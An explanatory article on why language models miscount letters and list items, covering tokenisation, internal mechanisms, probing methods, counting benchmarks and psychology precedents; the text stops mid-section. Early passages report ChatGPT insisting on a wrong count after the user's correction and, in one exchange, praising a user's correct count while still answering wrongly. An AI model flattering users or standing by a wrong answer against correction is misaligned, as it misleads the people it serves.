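# What language models' miscounts on simple strings reveal about their internal representations

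## How language models read text, and why a miscount is informative

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and they answer a question by making that prediction repeatedly. A model that can handle much harder material can still miscount the letters in a word or the items in a list. Researchers treat these mistakes as evidence of how a model represents letters and quantities internally. They give models short generated strings for which a program can compute the correct answer, and they change one property of the string at a time to see how the model's answers change.

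*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User* (Landymore, 2026) reports a well-known recent miscount from a video of September 13, 2026, in which a content creator who goes by Husk asked ChatGPT's voice mode how many e's there are in "seventeen". It answered three, but there are four. It still gave three after spelling the word aloud with all four e's, and Husk's objections did not change its answer. It also named GPT-6 as its underlying model. An OpenAI employee corrected this in a reply to Husk, saying that ChatGPT Voice was still running on an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass a question to a stronger model but had not done so in the video.

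The correction limits what anyone can infer from the clip. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) explains that GPT-Live keeps the conversation going while delegating questions that need web search or deeper reasoning to a frontier model in the background. The spelling question evidently wasn't delegated, so the video is evidence about a fast conversational model, not the best model OpenAI had. Husk had already asked GPT-Live-1 the same question in July, on the day of its release. *OpenAI Just Can't Beat This TikToker* (Dellinger, 2026) reports that it answered incorrectly then too, with "two".

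The model may not have had the letters available, may have had them but counted them wrongly, or may have reached a total of four internally and still said "three". Its spelling the word aloud seems to rule out the first possibility only partly, because producing letters one after another is a different operation from having them all available when giving a count. The repeated threes add little evidence, since each new one followed an earlier "three" in the same conversation, which was by then part of the model's input. Outsiders cannot learn much more from this particular model. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, notes that GPT-Live takes speech in and puts speech out, and that OpenAI has not disclosed its architecture. Even the units in which it receives the word "seventeen" are unknown. To determine which step failed, researchers need to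 test many more strings on a model whose internals they can examine.

### The strawberry question

The standard example of a miscount, "How many r's are in strawberry?", is two years older. Language Log's *AIs on Rs in "strawberry"* (2024), a linguistics blog post, collected screenshots of the question in late August 2024, along with that week's coverage from TechCrunch and Inc. The usual wrong answer was two. In the exchange that Inc. printed, the user spelled the word out and counted three, but ChatGPT praised the user for a clever way of splitting the word and still answered two.

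Readers of the post added some anecdotal but pretty good observations. One reported that the chatbot got "raspberry" right, which also has three r's, so the trouble was not simply counting to three. Another pointed out that people who ask about the r's in "strawberry" usually want to know whether the ending has one or two. On that reading, the chatbot did not count the letters, and "two" was a sensible answer to a common question.

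The question spread at the same time as rumours of an OpenAI project called Strawberry. OpenAI's Noam Brown said the name was a coincidence (quoted in Willison, 2024), but the company used the joke when it introduced its o1 models that September. In one demonstration, o1-preview decoded a scrambled sentence to get "There are three R's in Strawberry" (SiliconANGLE, 2024).

*Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows that by November 2025 the most advanced models answered the original question correctly, but that small changes, such as an extra r in "strawberry" or a made-up word, could still cause errors. The paper also gives evidence that developers had trained recent models on the question. A correct answer of "three" may therefore be memorized, which is one reason researchers prefer newly generated strings to famous ones.

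In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) found that earlier work had attributed the original failure to the units in which models read text, the limits of the attention mechanism, and a lack of letter-level examples in training. To see how these explanations differ, one needs to know how a model processes a word.

### From letters to tokens

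A language model receives text as a sequence of numbers, not letters. A fixed procedure called the tokeniser produces this sequence by cutting the text into tokens and replacing each token with its number. A token may be a whole word, a fragment of a word, a single character or a short group of digits.

Tokens are a compromise between whole words and single letters. A vocabulary of whole words would be enormous and would still miss new words and names, while single letters would make every text several times longer and so require more computation. Most tokenisers use some version of byte-pair encoding, a 1994 compression method that Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015) adapted for translation systems in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*. The procedure starts with every word split into characters, plus a mark for the end of the word. It then repeatedly counts all adjacent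 pairs of symbols and merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol. The designer chooses only the number of merges, and the final vocabulary is the starting set of characters plus one new symbol per merge.

Their toy example has four words: "low", "lowest", "newer" and "wider". The letter "r" comes before an end-of-word mark twice, so those two symbols merge. Then "l" and "o" merge into "lo", and "lo" and "w" into "low". Finally, "e" merges with the "r" that carries the end mark to form a word-final "er". The tokeniser can now write "lower", which was not in the list, with two symbols, "low" and "er". Real tokenisers do the same at scale (GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 entries). Their merges depend on which sequences were frequent in the text they learned from, not directly on spelling, syllables or meaning.

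GPT-4's tokeniser splits "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and *How many Rs are in the word strawberry?* (legoktm, 2024) gives the numbers the model receives as 496, 675 and 15717. According to Fu and colleagues, the tokeniser of the later GPT-4o splits the word into "st", "raw" and "berry". Either way, the model has to count one r before "berry" and two within it. The number 15717 doesn't indicate that "berry" has two r's, so the model can only have learned that from other text. When legoktm typed the word with spaces between the letters, making each letter its own token, ChatGPT answered three, although legoktm had had mixed success with this trick before. Experiments are needed to find out how much information models have about the letters inside their tokens.

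### Layers, attention and the running state

The model uses each token number to look up a vector, a long list of numbers adjusted during training. From then on, it works with one vector per token position and passes these vectors through a stack of layers.

The layers do not replace the vectors. They add to them. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, gave the description that most later work follows, in which the vector at each position forms a *residual stream* that every layer reads from and writes to. Each layer has two parts, and *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, sets out the update in two steps, with x for the vector:

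x (halfway) = x + attention(x)

x (next layer) = x (halfway) + feed-forward(x (halfway))

Because each layer adds its output to a running sum, information from an early layer can persist to the final layer, but later layers can also obscure it. Both possibilities matter a lot for counting.

*Attention* is the part of the model that moves information between positions. At each position, it assigns a weight to every position it may read from and retrieves a weighted average of the information there. Averages are awkward for counting because the average of five identical vectors is the same as the average of ten. The model has to get the quantity from something else, such as information about position. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains in its introduction for non-experts that a position can read from itself and earlier positions, but never from later ones. In a list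 of apples, the fourth apple can draw on the first three but not on the fifth. A running total could therefore build up along the list, or the last position could gather everything at the end. If the question comes after the list, the model processes the list without any information about what it will have to count.

The *feed-forward* part, also called the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately, without access to the others. It can transform the information that attention has brought to a position, such as by turning a graded signal of "more r's than usual" into a signal specific to three.

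The *output head*, a matrix applied after the last layer, turns the final vector into one score for every token in the vocabulary. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, describes this step as a normalisation followed by multiplication with the matrix, also called the unembedding. A further calculation converts the scores into probabilities, from which the next token is chosen. The model has no separate output for numbers. "Two", "three" and "3" are vocabulary entries like "the" and "berry", and a count reaches the user only if it raises the score of the right entry above all the others.

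Each run through the model's layers produces one token. For a longer answer, the system appends that token to the text and runs the model again. If the model has to give a number without writing out any steps first, it answers in a *single pass*. The number of layers is fixed, so a list of five hundred items gets no more successive stages of processing than a list of five, although the model processes more positions in parallel.

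A model can instead count in a *reasoning trace*. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1 as a model that produces a long internal chain of thought before it responds. Every token of that text becomes input for the next run, so a model can write out a word letter by letter with a tally beside each letter, then read the tally back. Writing more gives the model more successive steps, but also more chances to make a mistake.

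### Three ways to look inside

Researchers cannot tell from a wrong count alone what caused it, so they also examine the model's vectors. Three methods are common in work on counting.

A *linear probe* is a simple regression or classifier that researchers train to read a quantity from a model's internal vectors. For counting, they run the model on thousands of lists, save one layer's vector h at the last item of each list, and fit weights w and a constant b so that w·h + b is as close as possible to the true count. If the formula also works on new lists, the count, or something correlated with it, is present at that layer. When the target is a category instead of a number, the probe is usually a logistic regression. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) trained one at every layer to detect hazards.

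It is hard to tell whether a probe has found a count or only something that moves with it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a wave of probing studies between 2016 and 2019 that catalogued the information present in model vectors, including sentence length, which is itself a count. They warn that researchers still need to consider what they can conclude from finding such information. In a list of only apples, the position of the last apple is practically the same as the count, so a probe that appears to find a total may have found a position. Even if the probe has found a total, the model may not use it to produce the answer.

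*Activation patching* tests whether a model's answer depends on a particular internal vector. Researchers run the model on a list of seven apples and on a list of five. They then rerun the five-apple list, but overwrite one vector, say the one at the final position in some middle layer, with its counterpart from the seven-apple run. If the answer changes from five to seven, that vector was enough to carry the count in that case. If the answer stays at five, the information that distinguishes the two lists lies elsewhere. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026), which applies patching to computer code, cautions that results depend on the pair of prompts, how large a piece the researcher swaps and the measure of success.

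With the *logit lens*, researchers apply the output head, the matrix normally used after the last layer, to the vector from an intermediate layer to see which token would rank first at that depth. Unlike a probe, the lens needs no training. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced it in 2020. On the strawberry question, one might, in principle, see "three" rank first in a middle layer and "two" rank first in a layer near the end. The lens is an approximation, though. Lincroft and colleagues point out that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token, so not seeing "three" is weaker evidence than seeing it.

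### Where a count can go wrong

These tools let researchers distinguish two kinds of error that look identical in a model's output. In a *representation failure*, the correct count is not present inside the model, so no later layer could have output it. In a *readout failure*, the correct count can be recovered from the internal vectors but does not reach the answer. For example, two models may both answer "two" when asked how many r's are in "strawberry", one because it never computed three and the other because it did but a later layer favoured "two". The first model would presumably need a better way of counting, and the second a better connection between its count and the words it produces.

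We often cannot tell these apart from the answers alone. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) tested several families of small open models on counting characters, where random guessing would score 33 percent, and most scored about that. The Gemma and Qwen models gave one fixed answer for most words, typically 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts. Models that never computed the count could produce these answers, but so could models that computed it and lost it in their last layers, which is the explanation the paper's title suggests. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about a different task, counting runs of one repeated token, and attributed the errors to a failure of routing. For the reasons above, whether the evidence for such claims holds up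 depends on patching at least as much as on probes.

A model's count can go wrong at several points between the question and the answer. The first is the *input units*. If tokens hide the letters, errors should depend on how the tokeniser cuts a word, and cutting the same word differently should change them. The second is the *running total* that the model builds up across positions. If the total becomes less precise as it grows, small counts should stay accurate and large ones should drift, whatever the items are. Errors at either of these points are representation failures. The third is the *readout*, where the model turns the total into a token. A fault there might make the model favour particular numbers, since some number tokens are much more common in text than others.

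The last place a miscount can arise is in the *written steps*, which exist only when the model writes a trace. The steps can be wrong. A sample trace in *From Outcome to Representation* (2026) first gives "strawberry" eight letters, then nine after spelling it without the y, and finally ten. The steps can also be right and the final answer wrong. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined long traces on the strawberry question that ended with an answer of 6 or 8. Those numbers matched the count of r's in the whole trace, or in its most recent stretch, rather than in the word alone.

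## Building a string task and reading its wrong answers

Almost any explanation fits a single miscount, so researchers collect hundreds and look for patterns. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) measured how well wrong answers on a list-counting test identify the model that gave them. One wrong answer, together with the list's length and type, identified the right model out of seven 39 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for guessing. A batch of 40 wrong answers identified it 93 percent of the time. Finding the cause of a recognisable pattern is harder and depends on how the researchers built the test.

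### Generating the strings

Work of this kind starts with a program that writes or selects the strings and computes the answers. In *CHARBENCH*, Uzan and Pinter (2026) turned questions such as "How many r's are in strawberry?" into short Python functions that return the answer. They applied these functions to 175,000 strings from a text collection, balanced across lengths from 4 to 10 characters. Because nobody has to label anything by hand, the test can be as large as the researchers' computing budget allows.

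Ait Hou and colleagues generated lists with a program that draws items from fixed pools (one has 48 common English nouns), joins them with spaces and puts them in brackets. A fixed random seed makes the lists the same on every run. The items were of five types: common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words from several languages mixed together, and random strings of consonants and digits. The program made twenty lists of each type at every length from 3 to 15, or 1,300 in total, and every model received the same lists.

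Researchers might vary the length of the string, the true count, the counted symbol, the separator between items, how common the words are, or how many tokens they take up, while keeping everything else fixed. In ordinary text these properties are correlated. Longer words tend to have more tokens and more repeated letters, so a model that fails on long words could be failing because of any of the three. A program that generates the strings can vary these properties separately, for example by keeping every string at twelve letters while the number of r's goes from one to six, then keeping three r's while the length changes.

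When every item in a list counts, the list's length equals the true count, so researchers have to vary something else. Ait Hou and colleagues put about 760 tokens of neutral filler before lists of 5 and 13 items. The accuracy of one model, Qwen 2.5-32B, fell from 100 to 90 percent on the short lists and from 5 percent to zero on the long ones, so a longer prompt did some harm but could not explain why 13 items were so much harder to count than 5. They also made lists in which one item was a two-word phrase such as "new york", so that the numbers of items and space-separated chunks differed by one. On lists with an even number of items, the model gave the number of items in roughly 65 to 78 percent of cases and the number of chunks in at most 12.5 percent.

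Some factors are hard to separate. Random strings take about four times as many tokens per item as common nouns, so comparing the two could test whether extra tokens make counting harder. But random strings are also more distinctive, which could make them easier to count.

In *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference*, a theoretical paper with no experiments, Boman (2026) recommends mixing real words with made-up ones, balancing counts and lengths, recording the exact token IDs each model receives, and putting every item through every condition. The last step lets researchers compare versions of the same item instead of sets of items that may differ in other ways. Boman also points out that typing a word with spaces between its letters changes the string itself, not only the tokens. A cleaner test is to give the model a different token sequence that decodes to the same text, but not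 every model's interface allows this.

The question and the scoring rule have to stay fixed too. Ait Hou and colleagues asked every model how many items were inside the brackets and told it to return only one integer. They always chose the most probable next token, so the output didn't depend on chance, and scored the first integer in the reply. For a model that reasons before answering, they scored the first integer after the reasoning.

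### Measuring the errors

The *signed error* is the model's answer minus the true count, so an answer of 9 for a list of 11 has a signed error of −2. Researchers usually average it over many lists to see whether a model tends to answer too high or too low, but errors in opposite directions can cancel. On lists of 15 rare words, Qwen 2.5-32B had a mean signed error of zero for this reason, though it was right only 15 percent of the time. It therefore helps to also report the *share of wrong answers that are too low*.

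A *confusion matrix* records how often a model gave each answer for each true count. It has a row for each true count and a column for each answer. Correct answers lie on the diagonal, and undercounts lie to the left of it. If a model has a *preferred wrong answer*, that answer's column has high values in many rows, because the model gives the same number for lists of different lengths. Researchers can measure this concentration as the most common wrong answer's share of all wrong answers.

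*Accuracy by length* shows where errors begin. *Accuracy by remainder* groups lengths by their remainder after division by a chosen number. Dividing by two separates even from odd lengths, and dividing by five or ten would show whether a model does better on round numbers. Ait Hou and colleagues calculated an even–odd gap by subtracting the accuracy on lengths 11, 13 and 15 from the accuracy on lengths 10, 12 and 14.

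A finer breakdown leaves fewer lists in each group. If a model gets 10 of 20 lists right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 70 percent. This is why Ait Hou and colleagues base their main claims on pooled comparisons, with 300 lists on each side of the even–odd gap, rather than on single groups of 20.

### Three models with the same accuracy

Accuracy leaves out a lot of information. In an invented example, three models each count the items in lists of 10 to 15 items, with the same number of lists of each length, and each model gets half of them right.

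| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | All lists of 10, 11 and 12 | All lists of 10, 12 and 14 | Half the lists of every length |
| Wrong answers | 12 for 13 items; 13 for 14 or 15 items | The even number just below or just above, equally often | One too low or one too high, equally often |
| Mean signed error | −0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answers that are too low | 100% | 50% | 50% |
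| Wrong answers that are even | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| Even–odd gap | 33 points | 100 points | 0 points |

Model A's running total seems to stop keeping up after 12. The next step would be to test longer lists, which would show whether its answers stay at 13 or keep rising slowly. They would also help estimate the model's counting capacity, the longest run it usually gets exactly right. Its 33-point even–odd gap is an accident, because each odd length in the comparison is one longer than its even partner, so any model that gets worse with length will show a gap. Ruling this out requires looking at neighbouring lengths. A limit on length can't explain accuracy that collapses at 11 and recovers at 12, as it does for some real models.

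For both Model B and Model C, half the answers are exact, a quarter are one too low and a quarter are one too high, so their accuracy, mean signed error and share of low answers are identical. Separating even from odd lengths, or even from odd wrong answers, distinguishes them. Model C's pattern suggests noise of a constant size rather than overlooked items, since longer lists would offer more chances to overlook one. However, lengths of 10 to 15 are too close together to test this well.

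Model B seems to have the clearest pattern, but at least two quite different mechanisms would produce it. The model might store the count coarsely, in steps of two. An 11 would then fall halfway between two steps and come out as 10 or 12, and no later layer could recover it. Or the model might store exactly 11 and lose it afterwards because something near the output raises the scores of even numbers. Suppose that, for a list of n items, the score of each possible answer k is

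score(k) = −(k − n)² + b if k is even

score(k) = −(k − n)² if k is odd

with b somewhat greater than 1. When n is 12, the answer 12 scores b and beats every rival. When n is 11, the correct answer scores 0, while 10 and 12 each score b − 1, which is more than 0. The even neighbours win, although the model had the exact count. In the terms introduced earlier, coarse storage is a representation failure and the preference for even answers is a readout failure, and the two give identical confusion matrices.

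Changing the question could help distinguish coarse storage from a preference for even answers. If the researcher asks for the number of items plus one, coarse storage should still cause errors on lists with an odd number of items, because 11 is still stored as 10 or 12, while a preference for even answers should now cause errors on lists with an even number, where the correct answer has become odd. But the model might handle the new question differently from the old one, so even a clear result wouldn't establish which explanation is right. Establishing that takes the probes and patching described above.

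Changing an input or an internal vector and measuring the change in error rate gives stronger evidence than a pattern alone, but it has limits. Boman defines a system's sensitivity at a given stage as the error rate without an intervention there minus the error rate with it. A positive value means that the intervention reduces errors, but not that this stage was their only cause, because changing an early stage changes everything after it. If spacing out the letters of "strawberry" changes a model's answer from "two" to "three", the tokens may have hidden the letters, or the spaced version may have given a weak counting procedure an easier input.

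### Precedents in psychology

Psychologists inferred mental units from people's errors long before language models existed. In 1976 Alice Healy published a study of letter detection, a task in which people read a passage and mark every instance of a given letter. As Greenberg and Koriat (1991) describe the finding, readers have more trouble detecting the t in "the" than in less common words such as "weather". Healy named this the missing-letter effect. On her account, readers recognise very familiar words as whole units, which makes the individual letters harder to notice. The effect is weaker when "the" appears in a scrambled sequence like "the ran boy", which seemed to show that some units are as large as phrases.

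Later researchers agreed on which letters readers missed but disputed the first explanation. "The" is very common, but it is also a function word, which does grammatical work and carries little meaning of its own. Koriat, Greenberg and Goldshmid (1991) separated the two properties in Hebrew, where some function words are single letters attached to the front of another word. Words with these prefixes were no more frequent than the words they were compared with, yet readers still missed the prefix letter. In *Syntactic Control of Letter Detection*, Koriat and Greenberg (1991) used nonwords, which nobody can know as familiar units. Readers missed more letters in a nonword when it stood where a function word would normally go. The new strings in these two studies showed that the first explanation was incomplete. In *The GO model*, a paper that brought the two camps together, Greenberg, Healy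 and colleagues accepted that neither explanation could account for all the observations.

John Seely Brown and Richard Burton did something similar with arithmetic. *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling* (Brown, Burton and colleagues, 1977) argues that pupils are good at following procedures but often follow the wrong ones. Whenever a column added up to ten or more, one boy wrote down the 1 he should have carried and dropped the other digit, so for 2,975 + 1,828 he got 3,191 instead of 4,803. His teacher had thought for much of the school year that his errors were random. That sum came from a word problem, and the teacher, who saw only the answer, concluded that he had trouble with word problems as well.

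To diagnose such "bugs", they broke addition and subtraction into small procedures, wrote faulty versions of each, and had a computer work out which faults would reproduce a pupil's answers across a whole set of problems. They made clear that one answer can have several causes, and that a pupil with several bugs can still get a problem right. They also built a game, BUGGY, in which teachers had to identify the bug of a simulated pupil. One team saw the pupil answer 13 for 17 + 5. They tried two similar problems and decided that the pupil was adding the carried digit to the units digit (7 + 5 is 12, and 1 + 2 is 3). Then the program tested them on 21 + 39. Their rule gives 51, but the pupil's answer was 15. Adding up all the digits regardless of column gives both 13 and 15. The team had been choosing problems for which both rules give the same answer, and it is easy to make the same mistake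 with a string task.

Brown and VanLehn report that successors of this system analysed the work of thousands of students, and VanLehn, in *Acquiring Procedural Skills From Lesson Sequences*, recalls a surprisingly large variety of bugs. But Young and O'Shea (1981) explained the same subtraction errors more simply, mostly as rules that pupils had left out or borrowed from other kinds of arithmetic. Their model covered about two-thirds of the errors in a set of over 1,500 problems, excluding slips in basic number facts. Orey and Burton (1992), in *The Trouble With Error Patterns*, noted that diagnostic programs of this kind had failed on about half of the children they analysed. A language model is easier to study in some ways, since researchers can give it as many subtraction problems as they like and inspect its internals.

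### Ways a string task can mislead

A model that cannot count will still be right sometimes. If a test has thirteen equally common answers, always giving the same one scores about 8 percent, but if most of the answers are 1, always answering 1 scores above 50 percent. In CharBench, a small Mistral model scored 72 percent at counting one letter in a word, ten points above a Llama model ten times its size. Its correctness also had the strongest negative correlation with the true count of any model tested. It may have been better at counting, but a habit of answering 1 would produce similar results, because most letters in a short word occur only once. Ait Hou and colleagues found that Gemma 2-9B gave the same mid-sized number for most longer lists. It was right when a list had that many items, and because the number was odd, the model scored 30 points higher on odd lengths than on even ones.

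Memorised answers cause similar trouble with famous words, as the strawberry question showed, but changing the word slightly can help to expose them. If a model still answers "three" after someone adds a fourth r to "strawberry", it may be repeating a memorised answer.

The wording of the question and the rule for extracting an answer from the reply can both create errors that have little to do with counting. Rewording the plain question left Qwen 2.5-32B's usual error pattern in place, but when Ait Hou and colleagues put their lists into a paragraph about a warehouse inventory, its accuracy on even lengths fell to 13 percent. An intermediate version of another model, OLMo 2-32B, almost always replied with text about writing a Python solution and gave no integer. They excluded that version because scoring its replies as miscounts would have treated a failure to follow instructions as a failure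 to count. A rule that takes the first integer would also wrongly record a 1 when a reply opens with a numbered list. Keeping the full replies and reading some of them can reveal such errors.

Repeating a question can make weak evidence look strong. If the model always takes the highest-scoring token, asking the same question a hundred times should give the same answer each time, which counts as one observation. If it picks tokens with some randomness, the repeats show how consistently it answers for that string but nothing about other strings, so fifty answers to each of ten strings are still evidence about only ten strings. Testing related models can have the same effect. Three of the four models in which Ait Hou and colleagues found a large even–odd gap come from the Qwen line, so they are hardly independent confirmations of one another.

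Finally, all-or-nothing scoring can make a gradual decline look like a threshold. Suppose another invented model keeps a running total that is off by a random amount, with a standard deviation of 3 percent of the true count, and rounds it to the nearest whole number. It would be exactly right on 99.9 percent of lists of 5 items, 90 percent of lists of 10, 60 percent of lists of 20 and 32 percent of lists of 40. On a graph of accuracy, the model seems to lose the ability to count soon after 10 items, though its relative precision is the same throughout. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues made a related argument in 2023 about abilities that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew, and attributed much of the suddenness to the choice of score. Plotting the average size of the error beside the accuracy helps prevent a false impression of a threshold, because the invented model's average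 error grows roughly in proportion to the length of the list once lists are long enough for rounding not to matter.

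## Letters inside tokens: do models miscount because they cannot see spelling?

The most popular explanation for the strawberry mistake is that the model receives token numbers instead of letters. If so, the error starts with how the input is represented, and being better at counting would not prevent it. A weaker version is that models learn some spelling from their training text, but incompletely.

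If models miscount because they cannot see spelling, errors should depend on how the tokeniser splits a word and be more common for letters in long tokens than in short ones. Most errors should disappear when every letter is its own token. Wrong answers should usually be too low, because a model can't count a letter it has no information about. If the problem is counting instead, errors should depend on how often the letter occurs, whichever tokens it is in. Researchers have reached opposite conclusions about which explanation is right. Most of the models they studied date from 2024 or earlier, so the error rates below describe older models, not the best ones available now.

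### Adding up the tokens

A model does not need to receive letters one at a time to count them. Boman gives the reason as a formula. If a tokeniser cuts a word into tokens t₁ to tₙ, then for any letter, say r,

r's in the word = r's in t₁ + r's in t₂ + … + r's in tₙ

A word's tokens join to spell it without overlapping, so every r belongs to exactly one token. Because the vocabulary is finite, a model could in principle store the number of r's in every token and add up the counts for the tokens in a word. For GPT-4o's split of "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", the sum is 0 + 1 + 2 = 3.

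The way a word is split into tokens can change with the surrounding text, since many tokenisers treat a word with a space before it as a different string from the bare word. If a tokeniser has a single token for "strawberry" with a leading space, the model has nothing to add, but it must have learned that this token contains three r's. If the word is split into ten single-letter tokens, the count for each token is trivial, but the model has ten numbers to add.

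A model that counts letters by recalling the count for each token and adding the counts can fail at either step. Suppose it recalls the right count for 90 percent of tokens and always adds correctly. It would get 90 percent of one-token words right but only about 73 percent of three-token words (0.9³), ignoring errors that cancel out. But shorter tokens may be easier to learn. If the model recalls the right count for 97 percent of the shorter tokens, it would get about 91 percent of three-token words right, almost the same as for one-token words. A study could therefore find no relationship between the number of tokens and errors even if every error came from faulty knowledge of spelling.

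The formula shows that counting letters from tokens is possible, but not that any trained model does it. To count this way, a model would first have to learn how its tokens are spelled.

### How much spelling a token's vector contains

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, trained a small network to spell a token from its embedding, the vector that a model looks up before its first layer. They trained it on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others. It spelled about a third of the test tokens perfectly when given embeddings from two English models, RoBERTa-Large and GPT2-Medium, and none when given random vectors. Some of its success came from similar words in the training set, since learning to spell "diver" makes "diving" easier. When they removed such words, the figure fell to about 17 percent. That is still far above zero, but it should be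 much higher if the embeddings contained the full spelling of every token.

Identifying which letters a token contains is easier than spelling it. Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained probes to detect whether a given letter occurs in a token. They reported a score of 94 out of 100 for GPT-J, the largest model they tested, compared with 48 for random vectors. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, dispute this figure because it matches the earlier paper's graph only for the letter z, and rare letters are easier to detect. In their test, which covered all letters and balanced token lengths, GPT-J's probe was right 84 percent of the time, where guessing would score 50. In a small model they trained themselves, accuracy was 80 percent for tokens of up to three letters and 62 percent for tokens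 of seven or more, which supports the idea that letters are harder to recover from longer tokens.

Part of this knowledge comes from grammar. Kaushal and Mahowald note that about 12 percent of English words contain a y, but 85 percent of adverbs do, so a model that treats a token as an adverb can infer that it probably contains a y. Neighbouring tokens also give clues. When Sato and Sasano cut words into three-letter pieces ("ent", "erp", "ris", "e"), their probe detected letters in later pieces 80 percent of the time but did no better than chance on the first piece of a word. They attribute the difference to English spelling, which limits the letters that can follow the previous piece. They also trained a model on text with every letter replaced at random, and a probe of that model still scored 58 percent, because the tokeniser's merging rules affect which tokens occur together.

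Such clues indicate which letters a token probably contains. They seem much less useful for telling whether "berry" has one r or two, and the additive formula needs that number. A probe for the presence of a letter can't test for this difference, since it gives "berry" and "bery" the same label. But both sets of probes read only the embedding, and later layers may add spelling information.

### Learning to spell late in training

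Ordinary text contains little direct evidence about spelling, because people rarely mention which letters are in a word. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied how long a model takes to learn spelling anyway. They trained small models on an artificial language in which each word was a single token made of four, six or eight random characters. The models had to carry out 19 kinds of instruction, none of which involved counting. Twelve were about characters, such as removing every r from a sentence or writing its words backwards.

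Accuracy on the character tasks stayed low for a long time and then rose abruptly. Larger vocabularies and longer tokens delayed the rise, roughly in proportion to the square root of vocabulary size times token length. For a model with 45 million parameters, doubling the vocabulary from 8,192 to 16,384 tokens delayed the rise from training step 180,000 to step 260,000, a factor of about 1.44, close to the predicted √2 (about 1.41).

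They then trained the same models with an added module of about a million parameters that let each token draw on its own letters. With the module, the 45-million-parameter model reached this point at step 53,000 with either vocabulary. The smallest model, using the smaller vocabulary, reached it at step 77,000 with the module but had not reached it after 750,000 steps without it. This well-controlled comparison shows that reading only tokens makes character skills much slower to learn. It doesn't show that large models lack these skills, because size also helped. A 150-million-parameter model without the module needed only 81,000 steps.

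A model that reads letters may not keep them in a usable form. Itzhak and Levy also tested CharacterBERT, which builds its word vectors from letters. In their stricter test, their network correctly spelled 13 percent of CharacterBERT's words, compared with 10 percent for a RoBERTa model that reads only tokens. In another experiment, they gave a new model embeddings that already contained each token's spelling. After a thousand training steps, it predicted text no better than a model that had started from random embeddings, so exact spelling may do little to help predict ordinary text.

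Models that read only characters or bytes avoid the problem, but Cosma and colleagues note that these models learn more slowly and need more data. A direct test of whether models miscount because they cannot see spelling would be to train two otherwise identical models, one on tokens and one on bytes, and give both the same counting questions. The module experiment comes close, but a model can remove the r's from a sentence without counting them.

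### Counting a letter and finding its place

In CharBench, the test of 175,000 strings described earlier, Uzan and Pinter compared counting with locating. For counting, models had to say, for example, how many times "s" appears in "mississippi" or how many different characters are in "balloon". For locating, they had to give the position, counted from zero, of the first "e" in "cheese" or the last "n" in "cinnamon". Uzan and Pinter tested seven models with public tokenisers, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B, and told them to reply with only the final number.

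They then correlated correctness with properties of each word. A correlation of −1 means correctness falls in a perfectly straight line as the property increases, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The table shows average accuracy for the seven models, followed by figures for GPT-4o, which did best on every task.

| Task | Average accuracy | GPT-4o accuracy | Correlation with word length | With the correct answer | With number of tokens | With length of the token holding the letter |
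|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count one letter | 77.3% | 89.5% | −0.10 | −0.34 | 0.01 | n/a |
| Count different letters | 48.0% | 65.5% | −0.30 | −0.10 | −0.11 | n/a |
| Find first position | 43.6% | 64.7% | −0.14 | −0.17 | 0.06 | −0.25 |
| Find last position | 32.4% | 63.1% | −0.18 | −0.13 | 0.02 | −0.26 |

When GPT-4o counted a letter, its errors were almost unrelated to the number of tokens and most strongly related to the number of times the letter occurred. Averaged over all seven models, the correlations were −0.05 for the number of tokens and −0.31 for the number of occurrences. When GPT-4o had to find a letter, the best predictor of failure was the length of the token that contained it.

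The difference makes sense in terms of the information each task needs. To count the r's in "strawberry", the model only needs to know that "berry" has two. To find the last r, it needs

position = total length of the earlier tokens + position inside the token

GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the position of the last r is 2 + 3 + 4 = 9: the lengths of the first two tokens plus the position of the last r in "berry". To calculate this, the model must have learned the length of every earlier token and the order of the letters inside the token it is searching. Longer tokens make this harder because the letter could be in more places. The popular explanation that models cannot see spelling therefore works better for errors in locating letters than for errors in counting them, though people usually cite it for counting.

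However, even the correlation of −0.26 accounts for only about 7 percent of the variation in correctness. For weaker models, guessing habits matter more. GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.3-70B were much more likely to find the last occurrence when it was near the end of the word, as one would expect if they tended to give a position near the end whatever the word was. As the invented example above shows, a near-zero correlation with the number of tokens doesn't rule out bad spelling, since cutting a word into more pieces could make each piece easier and the addition harder.

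### Repeated letters

Fu and colleagues tested the counting explanation more directly. They asked eight models how many times each letter appeared in each of 10,000 randomly chosen words, and marked a word as wrong if any of its counts was wrong. GPT-4o failed on 17 percent of the words, and most of the models failed on more than half.

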